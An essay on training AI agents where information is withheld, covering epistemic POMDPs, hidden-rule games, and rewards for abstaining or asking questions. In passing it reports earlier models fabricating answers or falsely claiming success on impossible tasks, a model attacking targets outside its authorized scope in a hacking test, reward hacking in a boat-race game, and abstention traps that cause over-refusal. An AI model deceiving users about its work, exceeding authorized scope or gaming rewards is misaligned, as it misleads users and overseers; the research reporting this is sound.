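Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The agent sees the whole state, so it gains nothing by remembering the past. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state. In poker, for example, a player can't see the other hands. Memory helps in a POMDP because earlier events hold clues to the hidden part of the state.

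Ghosh and colleagues describe testing in a new environment as a POMDP of a particular kind, the epistemic POMDP:

1. Training gives the agent some evidence $\mathcal{D}$, which fits many possible environments. Each environment $M$ has a probability $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$.
2. At the start of an episode, chance picks one of these environments without telling the agent which.
3. The agent acts there until the episode ends. It sees the ordinary state $s$, but the full state is the pair $(M, s)$.

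A policy $\pi$ then earns, on average,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its expected reward in environment $M$. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the policy's expected reward in testing, so the best policy for the POMDP is also the best one for the unfamiliar test. The proof assumes that the probabilities are right, meaning that the real environment comes from the distribution the agent assumed before training. That is a lot to assume when the test tasks differ in kind from the training tasks.

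### Guessing until right

Ghosh and colleagues turned image labeling into a game to show what goes wrong in practice. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and names the item. The game ends when the agent answers correctly. After a wrong answer, it loses a point and has to guess again about the same picture.

Suppose that, for one kind of new picture, the evidence from training gives a probability of 0.5 to "shirt", 0.3 to "coat" and 0.2 to "dress". An agent that starts with the likeliest label and crosses off each wrong one needs, on average,

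$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.7 \text{ guesses.}$$

An agent that always says "shirt" is right at once on half of these pictures and never succeeds on the other half.

| Strategy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Try the labels in order of probability, without repeating any | 1.7 |
| Say "shirt" first, then pick any of the three labels at random | 2.5 |
| Best strategy without memory: pick at random, with chances proportional to the square roots of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 2.9 |
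| Pick any of the three labels at random every time | 3.0 |
| Always say "shirt" | No limit, since half the pictures never end |

Most of the gain comes from remembering which guesses failed. Without memory, even the best strategy hardly beats picking at random.

Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning agent on 10,000 pictures, and it learned to repeat its first guess. They compared it with one agent that ruled out labels it had already tried and another that guessed at random after a first mistake. All three performed equally well in training, but the standard agent did worst on new pictures. It had learned the training pictures well enough to get them right the first time, so the reward never depended on what it would do after a mistake.

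A designer could withhold information by blurring some of the training pictures until a shirt and a coat look alike. The agent would then sometimes guess wrong in training, so its second guesses would matter. Ghosh and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they point out that some existing methods have a similar effect. For example, adding noise to what an agent sees partly hides its environment, and they suggest this may be why such methods help agents generalize.

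### Hedging when the agent can't find out

An uncertain agent sometimes does best by choosing an action that would be wrong if it knew more. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' proofs, the agent can stay put for 0 points or press one of two switches. In one environment the first switch earns 1 point and the second loses 2, and in the other these payoffs are swapped. If both environments are equally likely, pressing either switch loses half a point on average. An agent without memory should therefore stay put, although that is not the best action in either environment. An agent with memory could press a switch once, see the result and press the right one from then on.

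A refundable ticket to one of the two Portlands is a similar hedge. It costs more than necessary whichever city the user means, but it may still be the best purchase if the assistant can't find out which one that is.

Making an agent act more randomly is not a substitute for this, because the amount of randomness has to match the agent's uncertainty. In a maze like those it trained on, an agent should take the route it knows, and it should explore only when the maze looks unfamiliar. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an agent that acts randomly everywhere can do almost as badly as one that has learned nothing.

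Nobody can list every possible environment for a realistic task, so Ghosh and colleagues developed an approximate method called LEEP. It draws four overlapping samples from the training levels and trains a separate policy on each. Disagreement among the four policies suggests that the training levels don't settle what to do. LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives each action, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. A penalty during training keeps each policy close to the combined one.

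The team tested LEEP on four video games with computer-generated levels, using 200 levels for training. On new levels, it scored higher than PPO, a standard training algorithm, in three of the games. In the fourth, it matched PPO and gave steadier results across five random seeds. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO did worse on new mazes than it had before training, while LEEP did not.

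LEEP's success is better evidence for hedging than for withholding information. Its policies have no memory, so they can't rule out what has already failed. All four also see the full screen during training, as the PPO agent does.

### From random friction to hidden rules

Roboticists were varying the properties of simulated worlds before this theory appeared. In domain randomization, a designer trains a robot in simulation and changes features such as friction or surface textures from one run to the next. The designer wants behavior that works under many settings, including the real ones, which can't be measured exactly. Ghosh and colleagues cite several examples, including work from around 2017 on flying a real drone without training on any real images.

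If the robot doesn't receive the friction value, randomization both varies the value and withholds it. A robot without memory has to use one compromise that works tolerably on every surface, but one with memory can sense how far an object slides on the first push and adjust the second. Ghosh and colleagues think this helps explain why networks with memory did well in several such projects, including a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube.

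*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger DeepMind experiment that applied the idea to rules. DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in XLand, a simulated 3D world of colored objects. The rules determine what happens when objects meet. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they are near each other, leaving a purple cube. AdA always receives its goal, but the designers can either show it the rules or hide them in three ways.

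| What the designers hide | What the agent still knows |
|---|---|
| A whole rule | That a rule exists |
| An object, in every rule that mentions it | The rest of each rule, with a numbered placeholder for the object |
| The relation that triggers a rule | Which objects matter, but not what has to happen between them |

During training, AdA got between one and six trials at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. It kept its memory when the world was reset after each trial, so it could use what it learned from a failed experiment in the first trial to do better in the second. The rules changed from task to task, so memorizing any one set was useless. This was also true when Tamkin and colleagues trained a language model to work out a category from labeled sentences, but AdA had to produce its own evidence.

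The first test used 1,000 new tasks from the same source as the training tasks. Without further training, AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of them. In one task, where combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end, it tried different combinations, found one that worked, and carried it out faster in later trials.

With only one trial, AdA scored the same as an agent trained only on single trials. So practice at experimenting neither helped nor hurt its first attempt. The benefit came from what AdA found out during the test.

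The second test used 30 tasks written by hand. AdA's median score rose with practice about as steeply as human players' did, although the players reported control lag that may have lowered their scores. These tasks come closer to an out-of-distribution test, but they take place in the same world as the training tasks and have the same kinds of rules. AdA failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

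AdA's success depended on memory, task variety and the amount of practice. Agents that could look back at particular past moments adapted, but agents with a basic recurrent memory did not. Raising the number of possible training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion improved scores on new tasks, particularly for the larger of two models. Agents trained with up to six trials stopped improving after 13 trials, but agents trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory kept adapting for over half an hour.

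Bauer and colleagues credit AdA's ability to the variety of tasks, the memory and a curriculum that selected tasks at the edge of what the agent could do. Their main comparisons vary each of these, but not whether the rules are visible. Hidden rules clearly gave AdA a reason to experiment, but the study doesn't show how an agent would do on the same test after equally varied training with every rule visible.

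### Playing without instructions

Unlike XLand, the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, don't give the agent a specific goal. The model sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and an easy first level replaces instructions.

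Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished without having played them before. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. If a good human player needs 10 actions for a level and the model needs 20, the model gets a quarter of the credit. The games used for official scores are also deliberately different from the 25 public ones, so the benchmark is a stricter test of generalization than XLand's 1,000 tasks.

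At the launch in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between moves. In the second setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% in a similar setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Frontier models can now work out hidden rules and goals in small games as efficiently as people.

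The scores depend a surprising amount on memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. The test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This fits the theory well, since an agent can't benefit from experiments it has forgotten.

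Astra's notes give some idea of what such a memory contains. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next.

These scores are weak evidence about whether withholding information in training produced the ability. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment in general, and does not describe the tasks. Labs could also train a model on large numbers of games that imitate the test, which the foundation would count as overfitting. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with two earlier versions of the test. For instance, Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' number code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code.

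The foundation did show that human advice about strategy may not carry over from one game to another. It hired researchers to build supporting software around three of the public games, then tried the software on the others. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This gives some support to letting a model discover rules for itself, though the software helped the model during the test, not during training.

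As with flight requests, a fair test would compare two copies of one model. Both would train on the same varied games, but only one would get the rules. The designer would then test both copies on unfamiliar games, with and without instructions.

### When experiments stop working

An agent can discover a rule by acting only if the environment responds differently to right and wrong actions. In XLand the wrong pair of objects disappears, and in the image game a wrong label lowers the score by a point. But an assistant that books Portland, Oregon, for a user who means Portland, Maine, gets the same confirmation it would get for the right city. Making more bookings won't reveal what the user meant, but asking the user might.

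Mistakes also do little harm in these games. A bad XLand trial ends within 40 seconds, and some ARC-AGI-3 games let the player undo a move. But an agent that buys the wrong non-refundable ticket can't undo the purchase. The epistemic POMDP counts every loss during the test episode, so an experiment is worthwhile only if its gains make up for its losses before the episode ends. However, an agent trained where mistakes do almost no harm would learn to experiment more freely than it should.

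The problem is worse when the hidden rule is a prohibition. An agent in XLand loses little by triggering a rule to see what it does, but an assistant that discovers its employer's ban on non-refundable fares by buying one has already broken the ban. Training that rewards finding rules by trial and error could teach an agent to test prohibitions too.

A model can be good at discovering rules without picking up this habit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible hacking task and might attack something outside the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none, even though Astra is much better than Sol at games without instructions. However, OpenAI also trained Astra to respect boundaries, which probably explains its restraint more than practice with hidden rules does.

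Discovering how an environment works also doesn't correct a badly chosen reward. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) describes a boat-racing game whose designers added bonus targets along the course to help boats finish quickly. The highest score came from ignoring the race and hitting the targets, so an agent better at working out hidden rules would only have found that strategy sooner.

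The same theory that favors elimination in the image game can also favor a confident guess. If the game ended after one guess, right or wrong, the best policy would be to always name the most likely label. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that means saying "shirt" and being wrong half the time. A booking assistant that has one attempt, can't ask questions and earns a reward only for the right ticket would also do best by guessing, however well it estimated its own uncertainty.

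## Rewarding the model for saying that information is missing

To stop the booking assistant from guessing, a designer has to reward it for admitting that the city is missing. This matters most when the information is unrecoverable, because nobody will answer a question. (When somebody would, the question still costs the user time.)

### When guessing pays

Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for any other response. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ points on average by answering and 0 by declining, so it scores best by answering whenever it has any chance of being right. More generally, if a grader marks answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for declining, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*).

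Even a very poor guess is worthwhile under such grading. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn. A random date would be right about once in 365 attempts, so guessing would still score higher on average than declining to answer, which always scores zero.

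The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose the designer wants the model to answer only when it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$. The average reward for answering is then

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times\left(-\frac{t}{1-t}\right) = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0$ there is no penalty, and the formula reduces to $p$, the reward for guessing when only correctness counts. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, correct to 3.)

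Here is what an assistant would earn on average by booking a flight to the likelier Portland instead of declining:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong booking | Average reward if 50% sure | Average reward if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the assistant should decline if the two cities are equally likely and book if a clue makes one of them 80% likely. A designer can avoid negative scores by giving $t$ points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. This only shifts and rescales the rewards, so the same behavior still scores best.

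Kalai and colleagues exclude cases like Portland from their definition of an error. In their example, a user asks about phones but means landlines, so nobody can judge the answer from the question alone. The arithmetic still applies, because it requires only a probability that the answer will count as correct. But missing information limits how high that probability can be. A model that is 50% sure of a sum may become surer by working longer, but more reasoning won't reveal which Portland the user meant.

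The three scores also leave no obvious place for an assistant that names a city and says it is an assumption.

#### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question. No single level of caution is best for every penalty, so a model that isn't told the penalty has to guess how cautious to be. So the scoring rule is another piece of information that a designer can disclose or withhold.

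The penalty for wrong answers can change which of two models scores higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on that model, gives results for two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% and wrong on 26%, because it declined to answer about half of them. By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. But if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining scores 0, o4-mini averages −0.51 points and GPT-5-thinking-mini averages −0.04.

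In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the scoring rule and tested them on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models declined more often when the penalty was higher, so they did use the rule. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

They also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when one point is deducted for each wrong answer. A developer who compared versions by accuracy would reject the safeguard. Such comparisons are common, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the 2025 paper mark answers only as right or wrong.

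### Models trained only to be right

If rewarding only correct answers favors guessing, models trained that way should decline to answer less often. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this. It combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. In one question, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight.

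The benchmark covers six situations: missing context (as in the dog example), unclear intent, false premises, matters of opinion, questions nobody can answer, and events too recent for the model to know about. A response counts as abstaining if it avoids a definite answer, so a caveat or a clarifying question is enough. The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstains when a question calls for it. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

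Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in math and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate.

The team also tested Tülu 3, an open model with versions available from successive training stages. The early stages, which used sample responses and human preferences, improved abstention in most situations. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced it. This fits the arithmetic, though the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the tasks used with it.

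Requests with missing context were an exception. Abstention on these fell sharply during the first stage, before any reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that few of the sample responses were to requests of this kind. If so, a model could get worse at noticing missing context because nearly every request in its training was complete. That would be a good reason to remove information from some training requests, provided the sample responses identify what is missing.

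Neither larger models nor longer thinking improved abstention. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Longer thinking raised one reasoning model's accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of math problems and got worse on another.

The models may often have noticed that information was missing. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* also concludes that reasoning models recognize internally when a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. A system prompt describing when not to answer raised abstention without causing many unnecessary refusals. These results suggest that the models already have some of the missing skill and that training could bring it out with fairly little effort.

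### Adding problems that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested a direct remedy by replacing some training problems with unsolvable versions. The "tax" is that models decline to answer less often after ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before that training and 8% afterwards.

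The team began with 40,307 competition problems and set aside 300 for evaluation. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite problems in whichever of five ways suited each one, or leave a problem unchanged if none did.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete key information | Remove the starting number from a list of consecutive integers |
| Make key information vague | Replace the set of numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers" |
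| Add an unrealistic condition | Change a polynomial's listed values so that they no longer follow their own pattern |
| Refer to something absent | Ask for "the previous angle" when the problem describes only one |
| Delete the question | Describe five consecutive integers and their average, then ask nothing |

In one of the altered problems, the missing information can be hard to notice. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17, and the model must find the erased number. In the original, the integers begin with 1, so there must be 69 of them and the erased number is 7. The altered version omits the starting number, so the list could also run from 27 to 44, which would make the erased number 37. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. A model trained with unanswerable problems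 wrote that neither the starting number nor the length of the list was known, and declined to answer.

A model received a reward of 1 for answering an ordinary problem correctly or for saying "I don't know" to an altered one, and 0 for any other response. The researchers trained each of four models separately with 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the problems altered. With 10% altered, three of the four models learned to decline most unanswerable problems.

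| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Share declined (should be high)* | | | |
| New altered competition problems | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Unanswerable word problems written by people | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| Unanswerable factual questions | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.16 → 0.35 |
| *Share correct (should be high)* | | | |
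| GSM8K, school math | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| MATH-500, harder problems | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.43 → 0.40 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| AMC 2023, competition problems | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

*Each cell compares reinforcement learning on ordinary problems only with the same training when 10% of the problems are altered.*

The left-hand figures come from models that had already undergone ordinary reinforcement learning, so part of each gain restores what that training removed. But the gain is much larger than that loss. On the word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose to 0.85, compared with 0.30 before any reinforcement learning.

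The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed on the math tests. It needed a larger share of altered problems to improve on the unanswerable tests, where its average stayed around 0.15 with up to 10% altered problems and rose to about 0.9 with 30%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a version without instruction training, 1% had little effect, 10% raised the average to about 0.8, and 30% raised it to about 0.95.

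#### Why accuracy fell

The reward helps explain why a larger dose can reduce accuracy. Let $u$ be the model's estimate of the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and $p$ its chance of solving the problem if it is complete. Answering earns $(1-u)p$ on average and declining earns $u$, so declining is better when

$$u > (1-u)\,p.$$

A model that is certain it could solve the complete problem should decline only if $u$ exceeds 50%, but one that would solve it one time in ten should decline once $u$ exceeds about 9%. The reward therefore encourages a model to give up on hard problems even when it only slightly suspects that something is missing.

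The share of altered problems in training also affects when the model should decline. A model that couldn't tell altered problems from complete ones would have to use that share as $u$. With 10% altered, it should decline any problem it solves less than one time in nine. With 50% altered, it should decline any problem it isn't certain to solve. Real models can tell many of the problems apart, which weakens the incentive to decline answerable problems but doesn't remove it. Raising the share from zero to 50% lowered average accuracy on the answerable tests from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for the Llama model, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 0.50 and 0.53.

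Labeling errors may have added to the loss. Two of the researchers checked a random sample and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's alterations correct. Failed alterations typically leave a problem that is still solvable or that is broken in an obvious way. With a 10% mix, roughly 1.3% of training problems would have had a faulty alteration, and on the solvable ones the model was rewarded for giving up. The two checkers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the true error rate is uncertain. The 246 altered problems in the test set all passed a human check, so these errors mainly affect training.

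A later study found no such loss on difficult problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information (2026)* trained models on questions with missing premises and tested them on 450 hard math problems. The models solved slightly more problems than before the training and wrote shorter responses with less unproductive hesitation. But the study counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right, so a model could decline a solvable problem seven times and still get full credit. This measure could therefore hide some over-caution.

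#### What the models learned

The results on factual questions seem to be the strongest evidence of generalization. The models had trained only on math, yet Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 99% of questions such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge.

The study lacks the comparison needed to support that conclusion. All the factual questions were unanswerable, and all the answerable tests were in math or physics. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that didn't look like a solvable math problem would also have scored 99%. Including ordinary factual questions, such as the capital of France, would have shown whether this had happened. The math results are more convincing because the models declined most altered problems and still solved most of the school problems they had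 solved before.

The prompts raise another doubt, because Shi and colleagues added an instruction to every question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Users rarely write such instructions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning (2025)* reports that when a model trained with a similar instruction in half of its prompts was tested without it, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. That model and its training data were different, so Shi and colleagues' models might have done better. Still, the result resembles the inoculation experiments, where a behavior learned under one instruction could depend on that instruction or something like it.

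"I don't know" is also a rather poor response to missing information. It doesn't show whether the problem is too hard for the model or impossible for anyone to solve, or what the user needs to supply. The blackboard model explained the gap in its reasoning, but it would have earned the same reward without the explanation. Two of the five alterations make a problem contradictory or senseless instead of incomplete, yet the rewarded answer was still "I don't know". *Ask, Condition or Abstain (2026)* treats missing premises as a problem with several acceptable responses, as its title indicates. Its training set is also larger, with 120,000 problems, about 30% of which had a premise removed.

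### Why the right scores can still fail

In the hallucination-tax study, a wrong answer to a solvable problem earned 0, the same as declining to answer. The model therefore had no reason to say "I don't know" instead of guessing on a problem that it recognized as complete. A three-way reward, which scores right answers, wrong answers and declining separately, gives the model a reason to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

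The difference matters because one common reinforcement learning method has the model answer each question several times and favors the answers that beat the group's average reward. Suppose one response declines and another is a wrong guess. If both earn −1, training treats them the same, but if declining earns 0, training favors it over the guess. *TruthRL (2025)* compared the two rewards. Abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under the two-way reward but stayed at a meaningful level under the three-way reward.

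The same mechanism can make a model decline too often, especially at the start of training, when it still gets most questions wrong. Suppose it makes seven wrong guesses at −1 and declines once at 0. The group's average reward is −0.875, so training favors declining, even if the model could have learned the answer with practice. Once all eight responses decline, they earn the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. *KARL (2026)* calls this the abstention trap and reports that models did not recover from it.

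So a score that is right for a finished model may be wrong for one that is still learning. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. That rule is reasonable for an assistant in use, but a model that follows it early in training will stop attempting hard questions. A designer could introduce the penalty only after the model has had some practice, much as productive failure leaves first attempts ungraded, though this would be a new experiment.

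A less drastic option is to tune the size of the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models (2026)* varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But any fixed value builds one level of caution into the model, and a pharmacist may want a different level than someone planning a weekend. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets (2026)* notes that an earlier method trained a separate model for each penalty. Its own method trains one model that can follow different targets, much as a model is meant to follow Kalai and colleagues' stated scoring rules.

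### Removing content from requests to GPT-5

OpenAI has used this kind of training in a major commercial model. In the GPT-5 card, the company describes giving the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. It used three kinds of task:

- Coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access.
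- Research tasks in which the browser or other tools were switched off or returned errors.
- Requests from which OpenAI had removed important content, such as the image that a question was about.

The last of these is withheld information in the strict sense. OpenAI chose these settings because its earlier reasoning models had invented answers or claimed success in them.

The card compares gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5, with its predecessor, o3. For the missing-image test, OpenAI took questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, and deleted every image.

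| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing images, deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools, deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Coding, deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench, recall (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The improvement was large on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. On missing images, the failure rate fell by about 90%. AbstentionBench covers a much wider range of questions, and the share that GPT-5 wrongly answered fell only from 56% to 47%, or by about 16%. This is what one would expect if the model had mainly learned to report the particular kinds of missing information that appeared in training.

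Other explanations are possible. AbstentionBench includes matters of opinion and false premises, which have little to do with absent content, and the card doesn't break down the benchmark score by situation. An answer can also count as a failure to abstain without being deceptive, so the percentages measure different things. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in far more than this training. Showing how much the impossible tasks contributed would require a version of GPT-5 trained without them, which OpenAI didn't publish.

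#### Missing images again

The missing-image result got much worse two models later. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) compares GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking and divides the missing-image questions by how strictly they prescribe the form of the answer.

| Test (failure rate) | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing images, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing images, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
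| Browsing with broken tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real user traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI explains the increase partly by a conflict between instructions. Some questions included an instruction to output only an integer. A model that follows this instruction can't say that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized following it. These questions left the model no way to decline, unlike the prompt in Shi and colleagues' experiment, which supplied one.

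This explanation accounts for the difference between 88.8% and 54%, but not for the whole change. Under lenient rules, which didn't require a bare integer, the failure rate still rose by about 20 points. GPT-5.1 did about equally well under both kinds of rule, so the sensitivity to strict formats was also new. One plausible explanation is that training GPT-5.2 to follow instructions more closely made it less likely to report missing content, but OpenAI doesn't describe an experiment that tests this. If so, a designer should include training requests where content is missing and the format allows only a bare answer, and decide which response to reward.

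The failure rates of 9% for GPT-5 and 34% for GPT-5.1 don't show whether GPT-5.1 was worse, because OpenAI measured different things in the two cards. In the first, it counted responses that it classified as deceptive, and in the second, it measured whether the model attempted an answer at all. A response that noted the missing image and then offered a guess might pass the first test and fail the second. The comparisons within each card are safer, since OpenAI tested both models in the same way. They show a large improvement from o3 to GPT-5 and a large decline from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.4 and later models.

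The coding figures also need care because some of GPT-5.2's failures came from tasks that didn't match the code the model had to work on. In those cases, it tended to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success.

In real use, however, automated monitors that read the models' reasoning flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive, compared with 7.7% of GPT-5.1's. The monitors check for many kinds of deception, including invented citations and false claims about using tools, so a model can become more honest overall while getting worse at admitting that an image is missing.

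## Training the model to ask for what is missing

Reporting that an image is missing is honest but leaves the user without an answer. If the user can attach the image, asking for it is better. To train a model to ask, a designer must first decide how much to reward a question.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an assistant's likeliest reading of "Portland" is right with probability $p$. The right ticket is worth 1 point, the wrong one costs $L$ points, and a question costs the user $c$ points' worth of time. Booking at once earns, on average,

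$$p - (1-p)L.$$

If the user's reply settles the matter, asking first earns $1 - c$. Asking is therefore better when

$$c < (1-p)(1+L).$$

The first factor is the chance of a mistake. The second is the number of points a mistake loses: the point for the right ticket plus the penalty for the wrong one. When the assistant is 70% sure and tickets are refundable ($L = 0$), asking a question is worthwhile if it loses less than 0.3 points. If tickets are non-refundable and the penalty is 2, the limit rises to 0.9.

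| Chance that the likeliest reading is right | Highest acceptable cost of a question, $L = 0$ | Highest acceptable cost, $L = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The limit of 1.5 applies only if the assistant has to book something. If it could decline for 0 points, it would do that instead of guessing, and a question would be worth asking only if the penalty for asking were less than 1 point. The limits also fall if the user may not know the answer. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the user can answer, and the assistant guesses when they can't, every limit in the table is halved.

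In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi name two considerations that correspond to $c$ and $p$: how much the user values speed over care, and whether one reading of the request dominates.

The general version of this calculation is the value of information, which decision theorists worked out in the 1960s. For a question $q$ with possible replies $y$, it is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\, \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a)],$$

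where $U(a)$ is how well action $a$ serves the user. The first term is the expected result of the best action after hearing the reply, and the second is the expected result of the best action now. If the user has attached a hotel reservation in Maine, the assistant will book Maine whatever it asks about the city, so the terms are equal and the question is worth nothing. A question can also reduce uncertainty without being worth much. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. What the family is eating and what wood the table is made of are both unknown, but the wood matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalog.

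Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained a neural network to rank clarifying questions by how useful the expected answer would be. They used about 77,000 StackExchange posts on which readers had asked such questions.

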